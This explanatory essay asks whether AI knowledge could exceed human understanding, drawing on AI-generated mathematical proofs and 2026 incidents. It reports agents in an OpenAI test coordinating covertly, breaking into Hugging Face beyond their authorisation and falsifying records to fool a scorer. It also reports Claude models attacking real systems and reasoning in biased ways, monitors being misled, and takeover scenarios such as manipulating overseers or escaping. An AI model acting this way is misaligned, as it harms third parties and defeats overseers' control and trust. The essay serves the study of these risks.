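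OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a singularity can form. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. This is possible because a moving fluid's energy is proportional to its volume multiplied by the square of its speed. In a simplified example, if a region halves in length, width and height while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its energy halves. The difficulty was producing this behaviour through the fluid's own motion without applying an infinite force from outside.

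About 10,000 AI agents, copies of the model that could run programs and message each other, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the Lean code compiled as expected, and that mathematicians seem to agree on that basis that the proof is correct.

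A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why may be following an argument that no computer has checked.

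The Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted the Navier-Stokes proof when OpenAI announced it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

If Lean accepts a proof, and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, then the conclusion follows from the accepted rules of mathematics, no matter who or what wrote it. But people still have to decide whether the statement Lean checked is the one they meant.

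Suppose engineers want to prove that a bridge can carry every lorry under 40 tonnes, but mistakenly write the condition as "less than 40 tonnes and more than 400 tonnes". No lorry meets this condition, so the proof checker Lean would accept a proof of any claim about all such lorries, including that they can cross safely.

As with the five-state busy beaver, an expert can catch this kind of mistake by reading only the statement and the definitions it relies on. But the definitions in a research paper can be much harder to get right. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Meta claimed in May 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into formal code, but that the result was full of errors.

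A correct formal statement may still mean less than a reader assumes. In OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof answers the prize question. But it doesn't show that a flow could break down without an outside force.

People may also be unable to learn from a valid proof why the result is true. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a closely related problem, says that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Knowing only that the theorem is true doesn't provide those models. Mathematicians can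 rely on the theorem, but they can't yet reuse the ideas in its proof.

### Recognising what a result is worth

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem matters either. One step in the argument that superior knowledge would end human control is that people could not recognise the knowledge's value. This step fails for famous problems. Mathematicians, for example, offered a prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem 26 years before they had an answer.

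On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any computer program could solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times, the assumption has consequences for fields from computational biology to database management. If the disproof is correct, researchers in those fields already know which of their conclusions to re-examine, even if they can't understand any of the disproof.

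Answers to questions that nobody had asked are harder to judge. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. They suspected that the model had generated the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae. Buzzard could also be wrong about the 23 manuscripts that didn't seem relevant to him. Greek geometers, for example, would have had no reason to think that the ellipse mattered to astronomy.

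People can't always see what a theorem could be used for. This has little to do with AI, since it was also true of the ellipse, which people discovered. It also poses less of a threat to human control because people can refuse to act on a theorem whose use they don't see. The danger would come from an AI that recognised the use and acted on it before people did.

### When the test is wrong

In software, tests usually take the place of proofs. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A program runs tests on each answer and marks it right or wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that AI models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

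For example, suppose an AI is asked to make an online shop refuse negative prices. The request doesn't specify an error message. The programmer who originally fixed the problem chose "invalid price", and the test checks for those words. If the AI's program refuses negative prices with the message "price cannot be negative", it fails the test even though it does what the request asked.

A system that solved all 500 problems could lose credit for up to 82 of them this way and score about 84%. It might then look no better than a system that got the same score by making 80 real mistakes. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate their scores.

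SWE-bench Verified is an example of people failing to recognise correct work, because its faulty tests rejected correct programs. But the programs were not beyond human comprehension, since auditors who looked closely could tell that the tests were at fault.

Gaps in human records can also make an AI look more capable than it is. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the announcement relied on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful, but it had not solved the problems itself.

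### When experts judged well

Experts have often spotted bad AI research. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems with encrypted answers. The Sociable reports that AI systems available at the time confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that only two survived expert review. An internal OpenAI model did better, and after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the model's attempts were probably right. But Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that one attempt OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

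In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked for a similar judgement about research on AI. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These researchers were among the people best placed to judge, but they had already answered the questions in their own way and may have been slow to value a different approach. Two papers are also too few to show how often such judgements are right.

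In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI, Claude, had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The group could dispute who deserved credit only because its members understood the result well enough to recognise their own work in it.

In all these cases, the experts probably knew at least as much about the question as the AI did. The First Proof mathematicians already had the answers. Their success is evidence that people can spot confident mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they could judge a system that knew more than they did. First Proof also took place only about seven months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so experts who could easily correct an AI in February might have struggled with its successor in September.

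### Too difficult or too much to read

Experts may fail to check a result because they can't follow it, or because they have too many others to read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries of OpenAI's manuscripts overwhelming, because it runs to about 40 pages. Other mathematicians are also publishing work that used AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

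*Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture. Kogler posted his paper four hours later and considers it much better than OpenAI's proof.

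If every family in OpenAI's collection took two people ten days to check, one pair of mathematicians would need 3,720 days, or just over ten years, but 372 pairs could finish in ten days. Extra readers can speed up the checking, but they wouldn't help with a proof that no human could follow. In practice, only a few specialists can read each paper, and they have other work to do, so even an understandable result can go unchecked for years.

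AI can also reduce the work of checking. Anthropic announced in early September that its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal code in 11 days, and in November that they could now do it in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine gives another example, Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott first claimed the result in 2013, but people struggled to check his argument, which grew to more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026, the result had a formal proof checked by computer.

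Asking an AI for its opinion of a result is far less reliable than a Lean proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026) asked ChatGPT about the manuscripts, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT may have been right, but a person would have to work through the mathematics to know whether to believe it or the AI that produced the result.

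### Not understood, or not understood yet

None of these results is known to be beyond experts' understanding. The strongest evidence is that some experts have tried and failed to read a paper, and they often blame the writing. One senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". Buckmaster calls the Navier–Stokes manuscript "a terribly written paper". Gómez-Serrano complains that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, but he thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

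The Navier–Stokes result was not far ahead of human mathematics either. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, were nearing a related result using AI tools. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, which the company denies. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said everyone had expected this to be the next prize problem solved.

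Mathematicians were also used to relying on proofs that no one person had mastered. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages written by many mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it when Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a formal proof in late 2026. Axiom reports that it found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and fixable.

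The results that people have understood so far may be the easiest ones, and future models may produce much harder proofs, so a few successes can't show that people could understand every proof. A few months of failure wouldn't be enough to show that a proof is beyond human comprehension. Better evidence of that would be a result that Lean had confirmed but specialists still couldn't explain after years of work and patient teaching from the AI that found it.

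One candidate for such a test is a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI has not published. In October the company said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI has let five physicists decide what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. They can take their time because physicists already use the theory and its predictions match their measurements.

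## What AI systems knew when they exceeded their limits in 2026

Physicists can take their time checking a proof without risk, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can do damage before anyone has looked at its reasoning. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. If the agents had relied on knowledge beyond human comprehension, even experts with a good record of events should have struggled to explain the break-ins.

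### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access, but agents discussed tasks with each other. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

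Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated this with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

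The agents reached the internet through software flaws that nobody had known about, including OpenAI's engineers and the software's developer. This part of the incident most resembles superior knowledge, but human hackers also find and use unknown flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws to the developer, and the two companies reproduced them and checked the repairs. An expert who had seen the agents' plan in advance could have worked out that it would succeed, unlike the householder with the blueprint of an air conditioner. The agents were therefore not strongly uncontainable, even though they had options that people had not thought of.

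Speed and numbers helped the agents more than any deep insight. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access to several groups of machines. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to collect information for the others.

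### The mistake behind the attack

The agents were also wrong about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They held back because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the answers.

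The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get past a check that didn't exist. They never found a general way to do this during the period METR studied. They also made smaller mistakes. Some noticed a pattern in when their computers restarted and confidently predicted a restart that didn't come. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission.

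The attack went ahead even though some agents knew it broke the rules. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning that Hugging Face's systems were off limits. Another called the attack malicious and refused to join. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Trying to pass a test was enough to lead the agents to do this, without any hostility to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

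### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board during a test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 5 July OpenAI investigated a crash and found that agents had taken over the shared software they were using to communicate. It rebuilt the software and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

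Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

The staff who investigated on 27 June could see what the agents were doing, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for its response did not grasp why the message board mattered. This partly resembles the claim that people cannot recognise what an AI's knowledge is worth. But nothing about the message board was beyond human comprehension, and OpenAI could explain its significance once it knew about the attack. A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which agents communicated without permission might have prevented the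 attack, even if nobody had foreseen it.

### Open doors in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which versions of Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

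The mistake in setting up the tests allowed Claude to get into the organisations' systems using basic methods, and Anthropic says Claude did not find or exploit any complex flaws. Each test run involved a single copy of Claude, so these breaches didn't depend on many agents working together.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic identified them only on 24 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, which is a worse sign for human control than the methods Claude used, because people can't stop something they don't know about.

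Claude Mythos 5 failed in a different way when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, where it took actions they had not authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this incident separately from the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July. A better barrier around the model during testing would have prevented those breaches, but it would not stop a model from misusing access that people meant it to have.

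### Reading what a model writes as it works

Investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI says its models are "highly explicit" in this text about trying to deceive the automated scorer. METR found that when agents discussed altering the records of their actions, they wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. About 7% of the records METR examined contained some falsified actions. The falsifications it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

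OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and the alarm on 27 June shows that an alert isn't enough if nobody stops the test.

Written reasoning can also mislead people. In its July report, Anthropic relied on what its models had written to say that they had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

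The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Researchers tested whether this explained its behavior by restarting the model from various points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

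When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier reasoning, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task.

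Researchers also examined the activity inside the model's neural network and found weak evidence that some of its written statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This evidence can't establish that the model knew the truth and concealed it, but the internal activity gives people a second source to compare with what the model writes.

The bias could also mislead other AI systems. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block dangerous behaviour as it happens, reliably caught the incident.

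### Hidden reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning

If Mythos 5 internally represented that it was on the real internet while writing that it wasn't, its reasoning was hidden but not beyond human comprehension. Anyone can understand the sentence "these computers are real". As with the missing diamond in the vault, people would only need a way to get at the information.

People would be unable to understand reasoning beyond human comprehension even if they had a complete and honest record of it. To show that an AI had reasoned this way, investigators would need to rule out concealment and missing data, then give specialists enough time to study the record. None of the 2026 investigations reported reasoning that met this test.

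The investigators did find far more text than anyone could read, the same difficulty that mathematicians face with AI proofs. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them several million tokens long, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so a record of three million tokens would contain about 2.25 million words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 150 hours. If every record were that long, one person would need nearly 100 years of full-time work to read them all.

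They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. METR saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they were.

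The investigators therefore partly depended on the kind of system they were investigating. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors, so the underlying difficulty was the amount of material.

The agents' private shorthand came closer to being unreadable. They filled their messages with abbreviations and labels that other agents seemed to understand immediately but investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR suggests the agents understood each other so easily because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. METR was also unsure what some passages of the agents' reasoning meant. If models came to write all their reasoning in such shorthand, people might be unable to understand even simple plans in time to stop them.

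### What investigators still could not explain

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited its investigation. METR could not examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training or what happened after 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement, which gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

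OpenAI found that agents had sometimes received rewards during training after getting around a task's limits, and that such behaviour became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack. Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. People therefore understand how the agents broke in much better than why training produced models that would do it. Nobody has shown that the models know why either, so this second gap is not a case of AI knowing something that people can't grasp.

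### Getting control back

The agents broke out of their restrictions, but people did not permanently lose the ability to stop them. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and on 29 July it found and stopped one remaining version. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

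OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem, in early July, failed within days. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrative access to OpenAI's software. Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and other systems may be able to use what it leaves behind.

These agents were also easier to stop than a system trying to stay in control would be. They wrote openly about their plans and made little effort to hide from people. When some of them lost access to systems they had been using, one concluded that a service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A more capable system might realise that people were shutting it out, and might have prepared another way back in.

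## Whether greater knowledge would give almost unlimited power

OpenAI and Anthropic shut down the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026. Some writers believe nobody could shut down a superintelligence, because its knowledge would give it "godlike" powers. The word can mean that a system knows everything, that it can do anything, or only that it seems that way to observers.

In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that the loudest predictions of this kind come from people who are building AI themselves, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. He says the predictions make these people seem indispensable and distract governments from present harms, such as those to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs. He has a point about who benefits,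 but that doesn't make the predictions false, and Good and Vinge made similar ones decades before OpenAI existed.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. It would know both the past and the future with certainty.

Few writers claim that an AI could do anything at all, since it would still have to obey the laws of physics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the more limited claim that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his 2014 book.

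The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. His remark describes how a technology looks to observers, so it supports the claim that an AI might seem godlike, but not that its power would be almost unlimited. A smartphone would have looked like magic in 1800, but its owner could not have called anyone or recharged it. Simple methods can also look like magic, as they do at a conjuring show. An AI that seemed godlike could still gain some power if people were so impressed that they stopped questioning its advice.

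### The case for vast power

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", areas in which a system that was far better than people might gain control over them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, explains what such a system could use them for:

- Intelligence amplification would let it make itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing would help it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition.
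- Social manipulation would help it win support or persuade people to release it.
- Hacking would let it steal money and computing power, or escape.
- Technology research would let it invent weapons and other tools.
- Economic productivity would let it earn money to pay for everything else.

A system wouldn't need all six of these abilities from the start. An AI that was good only at AI research might use that skill to give itself social skills, and one that was good at hacking could steal the computers it needed for the research. Some of these abilities already exist in part, since OpenAI's agents hacked into a company and other AI systems have out-argued champion debaters. But a system could be better than everyone in all six areas and still face limits in each.

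The history of technology suggests how large an AI's advantage might be. In 1926 nobody had a nuclear weapon, a satellite or a digital computer, and a country with the weapons of 1926 would have almost no chance in a war against one with the weapons of 2026. If an AI could do a century's research in a few years, it might gain a similar advantage over everyone else. But the modern country would win because it had modern weapons, and just knowing how to make them wouldn't be enough. If somebody had sent the design of a modern computer chip to engineers in 1926, they would probably have needed decades to build the factories and machines to make it.

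New physics might also allow things nobody has thought of. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, and they have no tested theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, so today's physics is almost certainly incomplete. Filling earlier gaps made major new technologies possible. People who knew only the physics of 1890 could not have designed a nuclear reactor or a transistor.

However, new theories usually agree with old ones wherever people have tested the old ones thoroughly. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges, although Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. The next theory might matter only inside black holes, or at energies no machine can reach. Today's physics may not set the limits of what an AI could do, but we can't infer from this that an AI would find a useful way around them.

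### What chaos puts out of reach

Laplace's intelligence would need perfect information. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why nearly perfect information would not be enough. Their article for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concerns chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Even someone who perfectly understood the rules of such a system could not make reliable long-range forecasts from slightly inaccurate measurements.

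Suppose that the first measurement is wrong by δ₀. After a time t, the error has grown to about δ₀ × e^(λt), where λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent, which is larger the faster errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error we can accept. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) uses the same formula with an extra constant. Because of the logarithm (ln), T increases very slowly as measurements improve.

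*You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, with 5 cm gaps between them. Two balls on slightly different paths strike a disk at slightly different angles, rebound in different directions and move further apart before they reach the next disk. The distance between them grows at least fivefold with each collision, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per collision. The table shows how many collisions it takes for the error to reach 2 cm, when a ball that should hit the centre of a disk might miss it.

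| Error in the starting position | Collisions until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | about 3 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | about 12 |
| One trillionth of the width of an atom | about 29 |

Measuring a trillion times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 17 collisions, because each collision multiplies the error by about five and 5¹⁷ is roughly a trillion. Quantum mechanics rules out even this improvement. Fixing the ball's position more exactly than the width of an atom would make its speed less certain, and the path would become unpredictable again after a similar number of collisions, however intelligent the predictor.

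Weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson write that detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days, when historical averages do better. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a harsher possibility, in which small errors grow faster than large ones. If one improvement in measurement added a week of useful forecasts and the next added half a week, with each later gain half the one before, no number of improvements would add two weeks in total. Lorenz later accepted that his model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere.

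It is uncertain how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to search for starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts for 2020. Adjusting the recorded conditions reduced the average error of ten-day forecasts by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

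But Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do in advance. When they used the same conditions in a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, so some of the adjustments probably just compensated for GraphCast's faults. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* also reports that AI models fail to capture how tiny disturbances grow in the atmosphere, which may make the weather look more predictable than it is. A superintelligence might forecast the weather further ahead than people can, but this study gives no reason to think it could forecast it a year ahead.

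Ganguly also argues that no AI could work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict, though he doesn't claim a complete proof. Like the undecidability of the halting problem, this would rule out only a method that works in every case. Weather forecasters, for example, find out how long their own forecasts remain useful by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed.

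Chaos rules out some of the wilder stories about escape. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that makes its overseer speak to the next person in a slightly different tone. The change starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories making tiny machines that kill everyone. No system could plan this, because the chain would eventually pass through something chaotic.

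Human brains may be partly chaotic. AI Impacts estimates that small errors in a simulation of chaotic brain activity would become important in less than a second, so even a nearly perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. Nobody has yet simulated the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, although researchers have known since 1986 how those neurons connect. An AI therefore probably couldn't choose its words by testing them on an exact simulation of its overseer. It might not need to, because human fraudsters deceive people without simulating them. They use stories that usually work and change the story if the victim hesitates.

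### Steering without predicting

Heninger accepts that skilled pinball players avoid the part of the table where the ball is unpredictable. They catch the ball with the flippers, then send it up ramps that score points and return it to the flippers. In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the LessWrong forum, one reader quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by tiredness. If that is right, the 12-collision limit on prediction hardly restricts their scores.

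A player can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose a magnet moves the ball to within 0.1 mm of its intended path after every collision. The error grows to 0.5 mm by the next collision, and the magnet reduces it again. The error would stay this small for a thousand collisions, even though without the magnet nobody could predict the ball's path for more than about three collisions. The forum discussion gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that rapid vibration can keep a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, standing upright.

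An AI that wanted to steer people or markets over a long period would have to keep observing and influencing them because, as AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains, a controller must be able to make the right kind of correction before an error grows too large. This continued contact would give the AI's overseers a chance to notice and cut off its access.

People can also make themselves harder to steer. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that opponents who react quickly can undo the influence of someone much more intelligent, especially if they base their decisions on unpredictable random numbers. For example, overseers could roll dice to decide which of an AI's actions to inspect, so the AI could not know in advance which ones would be checked.

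*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects more broadly that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, people could not have carried out any either. Anyone who claims that an AI would do little better than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. That is hard to believe, because scientists keep finding more.

### What thinking cannot replace

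An AI may have a plan and still have to wait for an experiment, a machine or somebody's permission to carry it out. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that chess is a misleading comparison. A chess program can calculate the consequences of a move, but inventors usually have to build something to find out whether it works. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament.

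Lee also expects AI to level off near human ability at many tasks once it has learned what people know. He compares AI to a physics student who has read 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this prediction, at least in mathematics, where a system can find new proofs by reasoning alone, but they don't affect his point about experiments.

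Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might secretly manufacture enormous numbers of microscopic robots. Lee thinks this would take years of trial and error, and probably machines as expensive as those that make advanced computer chips. When Lee interviewed him, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them.

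Greater knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed. If a better theory had let Edison rule out 90% of his 1,600 materials in advance, he would have had only 160 left to test. But he would still have needed a workshop, and an AI would still need a way to start building things.

Lee's other argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies and arms manufacturers, for example, would not willingly share what they know with a rogue AI. The AI could steal some of this knowledge, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. It would have more trouble getting knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which machine in a factory tends to overheat.

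The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", emphasise how slowly organisations adopt inventions. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be even more careful with AI. Slow adoption limits how much power organisations will hand over, but it doesn't stop a system from taking power without permission, just as it didn't stop Hugging Face from being attacked by agents it had not chosen to adopt.

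Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems beat experts in the 2026 persuasion experiments, but the people they persuaded had little to lose. Persuading an engineer to do something that could get her fired would be much harder.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how much more a system could achieve by becoming more intelligent when something else is in short supply. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, adapting an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a more intelligent system would still have to wait for cells to grow, might lack useful data, and would face laws that forbid some experiments on people.

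Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually. He predicts that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Progress at about ten times the normal speed would transform medicine, but it would be far from unlimited power.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because detailed predictions soon become impossible. As evidence, they point out that doctors, lawyers and economists in Sweden have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this conclusion is probably wrong, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. It also suggests that the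 Swedish leaders may score lower because leaders need other qualities, such as charisma, at the expense of some intelligence.

### Copies, speed and willing helpers

An AI doesn't have to work alone or at human speed. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader imagines a system equivalent to 10 trillion unusually intelligent and conscientious people, each working 100 times faster than normal. In one year it could do as much thinking as today's 8 billion people could in 125,000 years. It could do far more than humanity can, even without knowing everything. But the reader also assumes it has trillions of robot bodies, and a system with those would already have overcome most of the physical limits Lee describes.

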